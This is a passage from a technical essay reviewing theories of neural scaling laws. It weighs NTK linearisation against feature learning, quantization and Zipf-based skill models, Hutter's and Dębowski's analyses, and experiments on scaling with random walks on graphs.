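where ∇f lists the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. The right-hand side is linear in w, so training it amounts to linear regression with those derivatives, the features of the neural tangent kernel (NTK), held fixed. The approximation works as long as the weights move too little to change the derivatives. In the setup that NTK theory assumes, a layer of width m spreads the work over m neurons, so each weight moves by an amount proportional to 1/√m. As m grows, the trained network therefore converges to a linear model.

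Theorists call this lazy training. When the features change, they call it rich training, or feature learning. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that which one occurs depends on the network's width, the learning rate and the size of the initial weights, and that real networks often operate far from the lazy limit.

The limit is one argument for premise 5. Another is that Maloney and colleagues' model reproduces the main features of scaling laws without feature learning. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) also reports evidence that language models are nearly linear during fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. But scaling laws mostly describe the initial training, which starts from random weights and has to change them much more.

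*Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* extends the linear result to Transformers that learn features, but the extension holds only if the tail of the kernel's spectrum stays stable during training. Experiments on image networks have begun to show whether it does.

### The ResNet test

Bordelon and colleagues tested their linear theory on ResNets, a family of deep image networks. The networks had to separate animate from inanimate objects in CIFAR-5M, a large set of computer-generated pictures in the style of CIFAR-10. They computed each network's NTK before training and measured the two quantities the theory needs. The eigenvalues fell with an exponent b of about 2.0, and the part of the target beyond direction K shrank as K^-0.15, so r was about 0.15.

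The formula r/(1+b) then gives a compute exponent of 0.05. The linearised networks matched this prediction closely across several widths, which supports premise 4 on realistic data. The exponent also depends heavily on the target. With the same spectrum and an even target, r would be 1 and the compute exponent 0.33, so halving the loss would take 8 times as much compute, compared with about a million times as much for the measured target. Its squared weights w_k² must *grow* with k, roughly as k^0.85, so the NTK's features suit this task poorly.

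Ordinary training of the same ResNets gave a lower loss and a clearly steeper compute curve, although Bordelon and colleagues report no exponent for it. The linear theory therefore correctly predicted the behaviour of networks that people would not use in practice.

One possible fix is to use the trained network's kernel instead. The kernel's spectrum flattened during training, with b falling from 2.0 to about 1.4, mostly early on, and its top direction explained a growing share of the task. But when Bordelon and colleagues put the trained kernel's exponents into the linear formula, the predicted loss still fell more slowly than the actual loss. The flattening is also evidence against the stable tail that the Transformer result assumes, at least for this network.

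### Data exponents of networks and their kernels

The most careful comparison of data exponents comes from Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. They trained convolutional image networks and the corresponding NTKs with the same optimizer and settings, chosen so that all of them would become identical at infinite width. One task was to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5M, and the other was to tell odd from even digits in photographs of house numbers. These are the exponents with which the test error fell as the amount of training data grew:

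| Model | Dogs and horses | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 0.28 |
| NTK at infinite width | 0.213 | 0.22 |
| NTK of the actual network before training | 0.185 | 0.19 |
| NTK after training on 16,000 images | 0.103 | |
| NTK after training on 64,000 images | 0.097 | |

On the first task, halving the error takes about 10 times as much data for the network, 26 times for the infinite-width NTK and 42 times for the network's own initial NTK. The ratio of each kernel's error to the network's therefore keeps growing as data increases.

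The last two rows are surprising, since a kernel from a partly trained network should suit the task better than a random one. The kernel from 64,000 images did make fewer errors than the kernel from 16,000, but its error fell more slowly with further data, probably because its features already contained much of what the network could learn from those first images.

Vyas and colleagues also took the NTK of a network trained on n images and fitted it to the same n images. The kernel's error was nearly the same as the network's. When they fitted kernels to a fixed set of 500 images, the error kept falling as the networks that produced the kernels were trained on more data, from 500 to about a million images. So at any one data size a linear model performs like the network, but the kernel changes with the data size, and no single spectrum describes the network's scaling curve.

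Vyas and colleagues found that for about the first 140 batches, half a pass through the data, the network behaved like its initial NTK and the kernel hardly improved. After that, the network stopped behaving like its initial NTK, and the kernel improved at a steady rate on logarithmic axes for the rest of the period they measured. Some earlier work had suggested nearly the opposite, that the kernel changes quickly at first and then settles, which would have allowed a linear theory of the later stages.

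#### How far the result reaches

The advantage remained after most changes to the training setup. Networks a quarter as wide and 16 times as wide as the standard one had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279. Removing momentum or using all the data at every step also made little difference.

The learning rate mattered more. Tripling it raised the exponent to 0.333, and dividing it by 10 lowered the exponent to 0.262. Dividing it by 1,000 gave 0.204, between the exponents of the two untrained kernels. Vyas and colleagues couldn't feasibly check whether the network's advantage disappears for infinitely small steps, but on a synthetic task where they could, the network still beat both kernels. Because the exponent depends on the learning rate, theories that treat training as a continuous flow may miss part of the effect.

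Very wide networks did become more like their NTKs, which made them worse. With 4,000 training images, the network's error first fell as width increased, then rose towards the infinite-width value. The theorem applies when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, but in practice it is usually much smaller. Language models are an extreme case, with layers tens of thousands wide and trillions of training tokens.

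Both tasks have only two classes, and the networks were large enough to fit their training data perfectly, which a language model trained in a single pass over its data can't do. The results show that premise 5 can fail for ordinary networks on realistic data, but the failure could be much larger or smaller for text.

### A solvable model that learns features

If features change, the linear formulas no longer apply, but the exponents may still be calculable. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, solved a simple case. Their model's output is

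f(x) = (1/N) w · Aψ(x)

where ψ(x) lists the eigenfunctions of the initial infinite-width kernel, the matrix A mixes them into N features, and w weights those features. With A frozen and random, this is the random-feature model of the linear theory. In the new version gradient descent also updates A. The updates stay within the space that the original N features span, so training can strengthen or weaken existing directions but can't create new ones.

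The effect depends on how hard the target is. The squared weights fall as k^-(r+1−b), so their sum is infinite if r is below b. Fitting such a hard target requires w to keep growing. The updates to A are proportional to w, so the features grow too. This increases the eigenvalues, and gradient descent learns directions with larger eigenvalues faster.

Suppose that the loss falls as t^-χ. The theory then shows that the kernel grows as t^(1−χ), so by time t the model has made as much progress as frozen features would make in a time of about t^(2−χ). Frozen features have a loss of t^-(r/b), and replacing t by t^(2−χ) gives

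χ = (r/b)(2 − χ), so χ = 2r/(b + r)

When r is much smaller than b, this is nearly double the linear exponent r/b. If r is above b, the weights stay bounded, the features soon stop growing, and the exponent doesn't change. Feature learning can still lower the loss on such an easy target, but only by a constant factor.

The exponent for model size remains r for a hard target, because N features can capture only N directions however long training lasts. Balancing time against size as before gives a compute exponent of 2r/(b + r + 2). The two example targets from the linear theory and the ResNet measurements are all hard:

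| Target | b | r | Time exponent, frozen → learned | Compute exponent, frozen → learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 → 0.50 | 0.20 → 0.25 |
| Concentrated | 1.5 | 1 | 0.67 → 0.80 | 0.40 → 0.44 |
| ResNet on CIFAR-5M | 2.0 | 0.15 | 0.075 → 0.14 | 0.05 → 0.07 |
| Easy | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 → 1.2 | 0.64 → 0.64 |

An even target has r = b − 1, so it is hard for every b. For the ResNet, the change in compute exponent looks small, but it cuts the compute needed to halve the loss from a factor of about a million to about 15,000. (For the easy target a different error term limits the compute exponent, so r/(1+b) does not apply.)

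#### How well it predicts real networks

Bordelon and colleagues first tested the formula on nonlinear networks with four layers, which learned functions of an angle. They could set b through the activation function and r through the target, and the predicted exponents were accurate for both hard and easy targets. The formula also worked well on a million computer-generated handwritten digits. On CIFAR-5M, the loss followed the prediction at first but later fell faster than the model allows. A likely reason is that the network built features outside the span of its initial ones, which cannot happen in the model.

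These results make the failure of premise 5 less damaging than it seems. In this model, the power law in the spectrum still leads to a power law in the loss, and b and r still determine the exponent, though through a different formula. A forecaster who used the linear formula would predict roughly the right kind of curve but much slower progress than actually occurs. The CIFAR-5M result shows that the corrected formula can also underestimate the rate of progress.

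Feature learning also permits combinations of exponents that frozen features can't produce. In a single pass with a fixed batch size, frozen features give α_D = r/b, which is always less than α_N = r because b is above 1. In the refitted DeepMind values, α_D is larger, at 0.366 compared with 0.348 for α_N. With feature learning, a spectrum with b = 1.55 and a target with r = 0.348 would give these values. This match is weak support, because two adjustable numbers can fit two measurements and the difference between the measurements is within their uncertainty. The model's targets also contain no noise, and noise causes the tighter ceiling on α_D that follows from Lin and colleagues' formulas.

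Feature learning may not always help. Maloney and colleagues sketched a different extension of the linear model, which adds a small term containing products of pairs of weights. To first order, this correction lowers the loss only if it opposes the linear model's remaining errors, and they note that it is easy to construct datasets where it adds to them. They left the calculation for power-law data to future work.

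### Width and feature learning in newer tests

Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling Curves*, tracked the NTK while scaling fully connected networks on three standard image datasets. They used Adam and cross-entropy, the usual choices for language models. Loss fell with an exponent of about 0.5 both when they widened a network trained on little data and when they trained a small network on more data.

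Wider networks had a higher effective rank, which measures how many directions of the NTK contribute to learning (the formula is the same as for Jha and Reagen's soft rank). But training on more data lowered the effective rank, perhaps because a small network has to discard the less useful directions. Equal loss exponents can therefore come from quite different changes in the features, so a theory that predicts the exponent correctly may still be wrong about the mechanism.

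These experiments scale the plentiful resource, for which the linear theory predicts an exponent of 1 regardless of the spectrum. Nikolaou and colleagues couldn't reproduce that value. They suggest that different learning rates and initial weights may explain why their results differ from those of earlier experiments.

They also looked for the width at which feature learning starts to fade, by comparing the growth of the NTK during training with its initial size and checking where the effective rank stopped rising. The transition came at a width of about 500 for images of handwritten digits and clothing, and about 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Some language models have much wider feed-forward layers, at 14,336 in Mistral-7B and 18,432 to 73,728 in Google's Gemma series.

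There are good reasons to doubt that the thresholds carry over to large language models, although if they did, those models would be well inside the kernel regime and premise 5 would be much better supported. The datasets were small, and a network trained on few examples needs to change its weights less. The threshold was higher for the harder dataset, and depth also affected the transition. A different choice of initial weights and learning rates can preserve feature learning at any width. Nikolaou and colleagues say that their widths do not directly generalise to Transformers.

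None of these comparisons between networks and their kernels includes a language model. A direct test would train Transformers of several sizes and their linearised copies on text, then compare the scaling exponents after fitting the irreducible loss separately.

### What a theory for language would still need

Language models minimise cross-entropy, which penalises errors very differently from squared error. If a model raises the probability of the correct token from 0.001 to 0.01, its squared error on that token's probability falls by only about 0.02, from 0.998 to 0.980. Its cross-entropy falls by 2.3 nats, about as much as the whole loss of a good language model. Improvements on rare tokens that barely change squared error can therefore greatly reduce cross-entropy. Cross-entropy also couples the directions, because raising one token's probability lowers the others', so even a linearised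 network no longer learns each direction independently. The output function may also impose its own exponent. Yizhou Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* attributes a training-time exponent of 1/3 to softmax and cross-entropy.

Text also arrives in sequences, whereas the linear theories treat examples as independent draws. A passage of 1,000 tokens gives a model 1,000 predictions, but they share a topic, an author and most of their context, so they carry less information than 1,000 separate examples. The features for each prediction also depend on earlier tokens through attention. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) includes these connections between tokens in its theory, but it keeps the network in the lazy regime and derives upper bounds on the loss. These bounds guarantee a minimum rate of improvement, which a network that learns features could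 exceed.

Adam and similar optimizers can change how loss scales with training time even in a linear model, as sign descent does on Zipfian text. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) says it is unknown how this effect combines with feature learning. A better optimizer might help a network find good features, so that the two effects reinforce each other. Or feature learning might already correct the imbalance between large and small eigenvalues, leaving less for the optimizer to correct. The paper cites mixed evidence from Muon, an optimizer that makes each update about equally large in all directions. Muon's advantage was substantial at moderate scale but smaller at 1.2 billion parameters, which would fit the second possibility.

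### Would any data with the same covariance scale the same way?

Some people who accept the linear account argue that we can learn little from a smooth fall in loss about what gives language models their useful abilities. If random features and a power-law spectrum are enough for a scaling law, they reason, then any data with the covariance of natural language would produce the same loss curve, even if it contained nothing that we would recognise as meaning. On their view, the curve reflects only pairwise statistics, and the models' useful abilities must come from something else.

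The claim about covariance is false as stated. Suppose two sources each produce texts of three binary tokens. In the first source, all three tokens are independent coin flips. In the second, the first two are independent coin flips and the third is 1 exactly when they differ. Every pair of tokens is independent in both sources, so the two sources have the same covariance matrix. But a model can learn to predict the third token perfectly in the second source, while its loss on that token in the first can't fall below 0.69 nats.

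Real networks can learn patterns that a linear model on the raw inputs cannot. In a synthetic task that Vyas and colleagues used, the label was the product of two of 30 hidden signs, and the network's inputs were noisy versions of all 30. Trained networks learned this task, even though no single input covaries with the label and such a linear model can therefore do no better than chance.

The claim can be defended by taking the relevant covariance to be that of the network's features, which may include products of inputs, but this makes the claim much weaker. The covariance of products depends on how three or four inputs vary together, so it is no longer a pairwise statistic of the data. With enough such features, the covariance matrix describes the whole distribution, so two datasets share a covariance matrix only if they have the same distribution.

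In a more direct test of the claim, Maloney and colleagues compared synthetic data with images of handwritten 7s and 9s. They gave the synthetic data as many inputs as the images and chose its spectral exponent to match the images' scaling exponent. The loss on the synthetic data still levelled off where the loss on the images kept falling, so matching the exponent was not enough to reproduce the images' scaling.

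For language, Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer Transformers on artificial text of increasing complexity. The simplest text reproduced only how often each token follows another in real text, while small Transformers generated the more complex texts. The average scaling exponent for these generated texts lay between those for the simplest text and natural language. Matching the statistics of adjacent tokens therefore doesn't reproduce the scaling of real text. The experiment doesn't rule out that matching the statistics of token pairs at *every* distance would reproduce it, but the coin-flip example shows that even this could fail.

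Millidge notes in the original post, *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025), however, that one can easily build synthetic datasets with other covariance structures and get very different scaling laws. This shows that covariance matters, but not that it is the only thing that does.

The deflationary conclusion partly holds even if large networks don't scale as linear models do. Random features can produce a power law, so a straight line on logarithmic axes is not evidence that a network has learned good representations. The exponent is more informative, since the networks in Vyas and colleagues' experiments improved faster than any of the fixed kernels tested. The level of the loss is more informative still, because a model that reaches 2.5 nats per token, far below what token frequencies alone allow, must have learned a great deal about how words depend on their context.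 The loss curve doesn't show which abilities come with that knowledge, or at what loss each appears.

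## Theories in which Zipf's law governs discrete facts and skills

A second family of theories divides what a model can learn into separate items, such as facts or skills, instead of the directions of variance used in the linear theories. These theories need no covariance matrix. A model learns common items first because they appear early and often in training. If the items' frequencies follow Zipf's law, the loss from the rare items not yet learned falls as a power law.

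### A learner that only memorises

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, looked for the simplest model with this behaviour. Each example is an item with a fixed label, and item i appears with probability p_i. The learner stores every labelled item it sees, so it makes an error only when the next item is new. The expected error after n examples is

E_n = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n

Each term is the probability that item i was absent from the first n examples and comes next.

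The factor (1 − p_i)^n is close to 1 if p_i is far below 1/n and close to 0 if p_i is far above it, so the learner has seen roughly the items with p_i above 1/n. Suppose that p_i ∝ i^-(1+a), which is Zipf's law with s = 1 + a. The last item above the threshold then has a rank K proportional to n^(1/(1+a)). The items beyond rank K have a total probability proportional to K^-a, so

E_n ∝ n^-(a/(1+a))

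With a = 1 and probabilities of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, Hutter's more exact formula gives an error of 0.886/√n after n examples, which is 8.9% after 100 examples and 0.89% after 10,000. With a = 0.1, the exponent is 0.091, so the error falls only from 77% to 51% over the same range. Halving the error then takes about 2,000 times as many examples, and with a = 0.01 it would take about 10^30 times as many.

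Word frequencies have s close to 1 and therefore a close to 0, so they produce almost no power law, as in the linear theory. If a learner had to see each of 50,000 Zipf-distributed tokens once to learn it, its error would be 51% after reading 1,000 tokens, 31% after 10,000, 12% after 100,000 and 0.6% after a million. Language models keep improving over trillions of tokens, so the items they learn can't simply be words.

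Hutter also found that Zipf's law isn't necessary for a power law in this model. If the probabilities fall exponentially with rank, the error still falls as 1/n. Zipf's law makes the exponent lower than 1, as it is in language models.

Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning. It has no model size to vary, and it never generalises from one item to another.

### Skills as the items

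Michaud and colleagues added model size and replaced memorised examples with skills. They call the basic units of a network's knowledge quanta. A quantum might be a single fact or a procedure such as adding two numbers. Their theory, the quantization model, rests on three hypotheses:

1. A network has either learned a quantum or not, and its loss depends on which quanta it has learned.
2. Some quanta are useful more often than others, and networks learn them in that order.
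3. The frequency with which the k-th quantum is useful is proportional to k^-(1+a).

If every missing quantum adds the same amount to the loss whenever it is needed, a network that has learned the first n quanta has a reducible loss proportional to n^-a. If each quantum also takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and α_N = a. If a network instead needs the same number of examples to learn each quantum, the rarest one it can learn has a frequency proportional to 1/D, so n ∝ D^(1/(1+a)) and α_D = a/(1+a), as in Hutter's model.

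These are also the exponents of single-pass linear regression with an even target and b = 1 + a. Measured exponents therefore can't show whether a network learns discrete skills or directions of variance. The two accounts differ in how individual predictions improve. If each prediction depends on one quantum, it should improve suddenly.

#### The parity experiment

Michaud and colleagues built a dataset in which the first and third hypotheses hold by design. Each input has 100 random bits and a label for one of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network must determine whether the number of 1s among three particular bits is odd or even, and it has to learn which three. The frequency of the kth most common subtask is proportional to k^-1.4, so a = 0.4.

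Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. The exponents only partly matched the theory. The theory predicts an exponent of 0.29 for training steps, but the measured value was about 0.45. One reason is that the time to learn a subtask grew as p_k^-0.81, more slowly than the expected p_k^-1, but using 0.81 in the derivation raises the prediction only to 0.35. The data exponent was also higher than predicted when a was small, which Michaud and colleagues attribute to stopping training before the networks had learned every subtask they could.

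Theorists have since derived scaling laws for discrete items in other simple settings. Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti (2023) derived them for associative memories, which are matrices that store pairs of inputs and outputs. Nam and colleagues (2024) solved a simplified model of this kind of task, which is called multitask sparse parity. Ren and colleagues (2025) proved that a two-layer network can learn the neurons of a "teacher" network abruptly, one after another, while its total loss falls smoothly.

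#### Order and difficulty

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, argue that a network next learns the skill with the highest ratio of frequency to difficulty, rather than simply the most frequent skill. In their account, difficulty depends on what the network already knows. Their experiments used parity tasks in which some answers build on others. When the composite tasks were only slightly more frequent than the simpler ones they build on, networks learned the simpler ones first. When the composite tasks were five times as frequent, networks learned most of them first, apparently by solving them directly instead of building on the simpler ones.

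*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) offers another account of the order in which networks learn skills. In its "Domino" model, a network starts on the next skill once it has finished the previous one. The paper derives equal exponents for parameters and training steps, which is closer to the refitted DeepMind values of 0.348 and 0.366 than the quantization model's prediction. However, both models give α_N = 0 at s = 1.

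### Looking for quanta in language models

On most tokens, the Pythia models improve gradually over several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues explain this by supposing that most predictions draw on many quanta, each of which adds a small improvement. This may be true, but it makes the first hypothesis hard to refute, because a sudden improvement can be attributed to one quantum and a gradual one to several. They acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation.

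They also tried to find quanta directly. If a model predicts two tokens by the same mechanism, changing that mechanism's parameters should affect both predictions similarly, so the gradients of the loss on the two tokens should be similar. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly with high confidence and grouped them by the similarity of their gradients. Many groups corresponded to recognisable skills, such as continuing a numbered list.

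If the theory is right, the groups' sizes should follow a power law with exponent 1 + α_N, which is 1.083 using Michaud and colleagues' estimate of α_N. They measured an exponent of 1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000, but put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, partly because the method gave about 1.1 on the parity data, where the true exponent was 1.4.

An uncertainty of 0.2 is small for a Zipf exponent but very large for α_N. The range from 1.04 to 1.44 allows any α_N between 0.04 and 0.44, which includes both Kaplan and colleagues' value of 0.076 and the refitted DeepMind value of 0.348. Halving the reducible loss takes a model about 30 million times larger if α_N is 0.04, but only about 5 times larger if it is 0.44. The agreement therefore provides very little support for the theory.

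The measurement isn't fully independent of word frequencies either. Most groups contained predictions of a single token, although usually for a consistent reason. If common tokens form large groups, Zipf's law for tokens could produce an exponent near 1 without any power law in skills. The sample also leaves out every prediction the model had not yet mastered, which are the ones a larger model would have to improve. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that researchers can identify quanta only after training, and that the quanta they identify often don't correspond to interpretable skills.

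### Zipf's law in board games

Researchers can test these theories on board games, where they can count how often each position occurs. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind algorithm that learns games by playing against itself. Its playing strength grows as a power of network size. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequencies of board positions followed Zipf's law with an exponent between about 0.8 and 1.0.

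The explanation resembles the one for random typing. If each position allows seven moves, the next turn has seven times as many possible positions, each about a seventh as frequent. This gives a curve with an exponent near 1 and steps that the rules of a real game smooth out. Random play also produces the law, so the law doesn't depend on skill or strategy.

AlphaZero's loss was lowest on the most frequent positions, even though a conventional solver needs far longer to evaluate them than rare ones. This supports the idea that frequency can matter more than difficulty. But the loss rose smoothly with rank, whereas under the quantization model it should jump sharply between learned and unlearned items. Positions also can't be the quanta, because a Zipf exponent of 1 or less would give an α_N of zero or below. Neumann and Gros treat them only as a proxy for skills.

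They also varied how randomly AlphaZero chose moves in test games. This changed both the Zipf exponent of the positions and the scaling exponent for playing strength, but the two exponents did not follow the linear relation that the theory predicts.

The failure was clearer in two other games, Oware and Checkers, where larger networks played worse beyond a certain size. Players remove pieces from the board in both games, so many games end in the same few positions, which are among the most frequent. In Oware, larger networks predicted late positions better and early ones worse, and during training the largest network lost some of what it had learned about early positions. In the quantization model, by contrast, a larger network keeps the more frequent skills and learns additional ones. Neumann and Gros suggest that the forgetting happens because the correct values of early positions keep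 changing as AlphaZero improves, which doesn't occur when training on fixed text.

### From facts to the information in a text

Dębowski (Journal of Machine Learning Research, 2026) connects Zipf's law to scaling through the information in a text. The central example is the Santa Fe process, in which every token states whether one of infinitely many numbered facts is true. A coin flip determined each fact's truth value in advance, so the first statement about fact 17 contains one bit of new information about the world, and later statements about it contain none.

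The argument has three steps, with β = 1/s:

- **Zipf's law to Heaps' law.** If the facts' frequencies follow Zipf's law with s above 1, the number of different facts in t statements grows as t^β. Real texts mention things in bursts, which weakens the result.
- **Heaps' law to Hilberg's hypothesis.** Every new fact must add at least some fixed amount of information that the other facts don't already imply. The information in the text then includes a part that grows at least as fast as t^β.
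- **Hilberg's hypothesis to scaling.** New facts keep appearing at a rate proportional to t^-(1−β), and a model can't predict facts that were absent from its training data or that it has no room to store.

If s = 1.25, for example, β is 0.8. Ten times as much text then contains 6.3 times as many distinct facts, and the rate at which new ones appear falls by 37%.

In the last theorem, Dębowski proves only a lower bound on the loss, which limits how fast the loss can fall by requiring α_D ≤ 1 − β and α_N ≤ (1 − β)/β. This is weaker than the usual summary, "Zipf's law implies neural scaling", because a model could improve much more slowly, or stop improving, without contradicting the theorem. The bound also applies to the hardest choice of test passage, so ordinary test loss might fall faster.

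With the published estimate of β = 0.8, the limits are 0.2 and 0.25, well below the refitted DeepMind exponents. An α_D of 0.366 would require β to be at most 0.63. Either the estimate doesn't apply to DeepMind's data, or one of the theorem's conditions fails.

Dębowski describes the division into facts and references as "highly idealized", and its main weakness is that it treats the facts as almost unrelated. Someone who knows the rules of French grammar can predict thousands of sentences without having seen them. If a model can infer many new facts from old ones, the second step overestimates how much information the new facts add. A simpler reading is that the "facts" are the arbitrary spellings of words, but this brings back the problem that s is close to 1 for words.

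Dębowski's two limits equal the exponents that Michaud and colleagues derived, and the limit on α_D also equals Hutter's data exponent. The agreement does not independently confirm these exponents because, as Dębowski notes, all three analyse essentially the same process.

### Why would skills follow a power law?

In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) objects that earlier theories assume a power law in the data without explaining why such different kinds of data would have one. Brill's answer uses percolation theory, which describes how clusters form when neighbouring points on a grid are connected at random.

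Each grid point is a possible input, and two neighbours are connected if the same function gives the right answer for both, so a cluster of connected points is a subtask. All the clusters are limited in size when connections are rare, but a single cluster dominates when they are common. At the threshold, cluster sizes follow a power law. On a grid with six or more dimensions, the k-th largest cluster has a size proportional to k^-2, which gives a = 1.

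The model also includes the older theory in which data lie on a smooth surface, or manifold, and the loss falls as a network approximates a function on it more finely. Above the threshold, the dominant cluster is such a manifold. At the threshold, every cluster is a four-dimensional manifold, and the scaling exponent depends on which is slower, learning new clusters or approximating each cluster's function. For networks with ReLU activations, both processes give the same exponent for model size.

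For a sufficiently powerful learner at the threshold, the theory gives α_N = 1 and α_D = 0.5, both higher than the measured values for language models. Brill treats these as limits on what training could achieve. He also notes that N in the theory counts effective degrees of freedom, which may differ from parameters. If the effective degrees of freedom grow in proportion to a model's width, α_N becomes 0.387, close to the refitted 0.348, but the theory doesn't determine how to convert between degrees of freedom and parameters.

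Brill tested the predictions on simulated clusters, using a nearest-neighbour method that received each point's cluster as an input. The results matched the predictions well, which confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that natural data contain such clusters or are near the threshold. Brill suggests that people choose datasets near the threshold because those below it are nearly random and those above it are very hard to learn.

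Minniti and colleagues derive the power law from how skills build on one another. General skills, such as recognising a noun phrase, support larger numbers of specialised ones, such as debugging a particular kind of loop, and each specialised skill is needed less often. If every level has twice as many skills as the one before and each is needed a third as often, frequency falls with rank k as k^-1.58. This is a plausible picture of language, but the derivation assumes that the two rates stay in a fixed ratio at every level, which is nearly equivalent to assuming the power law itself.

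### When new items run out

The supply of new items can end in two ways, which have opposite effects on the loss curve.

If the world contains a limited number of items, a learner with enough capacity eventually sees them all. In Hutter's model, the error then falls exponentially, at a rate set by the rarest item. With noisy labels and squared error, it falls as 1/n. The curve bends downwards in either case, as it does at the end of the spectrum in Maloney and colleagues' model. The bend starts early. Learning 100 of the 500 parity subtasks instead of 10 cuts the loss about 4-fold, compared with 2.5-fold if the list were endless.

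If the *training text* runs out first, the rarest items are missing from it or appear too seldom to learn. The loss then reaches a plateau as models grow, and only new text can lower it. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this case by training models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters repeatedly on 100 million to 400 million distinct tokens. Extra text helped larger models more, whereas the standard formula, which adds separate terms for parameters and data, implies that it helps every model equally.

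A formula based on the quantization model allows for this, because a small model has no room for the additional quanta. With U distinct tokens, it is

L = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+a)))^a

Its typical error was 0.013 nats, compared with 0.027 for the standard formula, which has one more parameter. A version with an adjustable transition between the two limits reduced the error to 0.008 nats. That version predicts that doubling the text from 200 million to 400 million tokens lowers the loss of an infinitely large model from 3.06 to 2.83 nats.

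This is useful evidence about the shape of the curve, but it isn't specific to discrete skills. The bottleneck formula of Maloney and colleagues, which comes from a linear model, also combines parameters and data inside one power. The best fit has an irreducible loss of only 0.31 nats per token, far below the 1.82 from the DeepMind refit. The datasets differ, but such a low value suggests that these experiments can't reliably determine the exponent or the irreducible loss.

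### Inferring the frequencies from the loss

Nobody has counted the skills in a text and found that their frequencies follow a power law. Researchers instead assume the power law and choose the exponent that reproduces a loss curve. If the theory were right, different measurements should give the same exponent:

| Source of the estimate | Zipf exponent of the skills (1 + a) |
|---|---|
| Pythia, α_N without irreducible loss | 1.08 |
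| Repeated text, Xu and colleagues | 1.14 |
| Pythia, groups of similar gradients | 1.24 (± 0.2 or more) |
| DeepMind refit, α_N | 1.35 |
| DeepMind refit, α_D | 1.58 |

Some variation is natural, since the datasets and fitting methods differ. But the last two values come from the same fit to the same models, and they imply different frequency distributions. The spread is too wide to be useful for forecasting, because halving the reducible loss requires a model about 4,000 times larger if the exponent is 1.08 and about 3 times larger if it is 1.58.

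Peter and Søgaard came closest to counting discrete facts and skills directly. They measured how often sparse-autoencoder features occur and found that the frequencies were only roughly Zipfian. Nobody has shown that a larger model learns these features in order of frequency.

Even a reliable count might not determine the exponent for language models. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies artificial grammars whose rules have Zipf-distributed frequencies. When a network classifies the resulting sequences, its error eventually falls with Hutter's exponent, a/(1+a). When it predicts the next token, the rule frequencies affect the details of the curve but not its exponent.

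## Scaling laws that arise without power laws in the data

To test whether scaling laws require power laws in the data, Barkeshli and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on random walks on graphs, a dataset built without power laws, and checked whether the loss still fell as a power law. Other researchers have proposed mechanisms inside the network that would produce a power law from many kinds of data, one through the width of its layers and another through training time. In June 2026, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* still called structure in the data a leading hypothesis.

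### Random walks on graphs

A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are joined by edges. A random walk starts at one node and moves at each step to a randomly chosen neighbour. If each node is treated as a token, a walk can be read as a text. A model trained on such walks only has to learn which nodes are neighbours, because the nodes visited before the current one don't help to predict the next.

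The main experiment used an Erdős–Rényi graph, in which every pair of nodes is equally likely to share an edge. It had 8,192 nodes and 53,292 edges, so a typical node had about 13 neighbours and few had many more. Node frequencies and the probabilities of moving to each neighbour were therefore nearly equal. A perfect model would have a loss of about 2.6 nats, compared with 9.0 for guessing among all the nodes.

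Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer Transformers on walks of 50 steps, using each walk once. They tried 14 learning rates with three random seeds each and kept the best result. They fitted the loss against model size N at each fixed amount of data D, and against D at each fixed N, always with a term for irreducible loss. The average exponents were α_N = 1.03 and α_D = 0.75, so halving the reducible loss takes a model about twice as large or about 2.5 times as much data.

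They repeated the experiment on other graphs, including a scale-free graph, which is built one node at a time, with new edges more likely to go to well-connected nodes. The share of its nodes with k edges falls as k^-3, and the node frequencies follow a power law with s = 0.5. The last two columns give the mean squared error of the best exponential curve divided by that of the power law.

| Graph | α_N | α_D | Advantage over exponential, N | Advantage over exponential, D |
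|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi, 1,000 nodes | 0.67 | 0.68 | 8 | 58 |
| Erdős–Rényi, 8,192 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 | 7 | 24 |
| Erdős–Rényi, 50,000 nodes | 2.44 | 1.36 | 3 | 8 |
| Scale-free, 8,192 nodes | 0.82 | 0.74 | 5 | 38 |

A power law in the data made little difference. The scale-free graph had similar exponents to the Erdős–Rényi graph of the same size, with a slightly worse fit for model size and a somewhat better fit for data.

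Smoother frequencies helped more. In one variant, Barkeshli and colleagues gave the edges random weights spread evenly over a logarithmic scale, so the probabilities of a node's next steps fell exponentially with rank. On the 50,000-node graph, the power law's advantage rose from 3 to 8 for model size and from 8 to 74 for data.

### What the random walks refute

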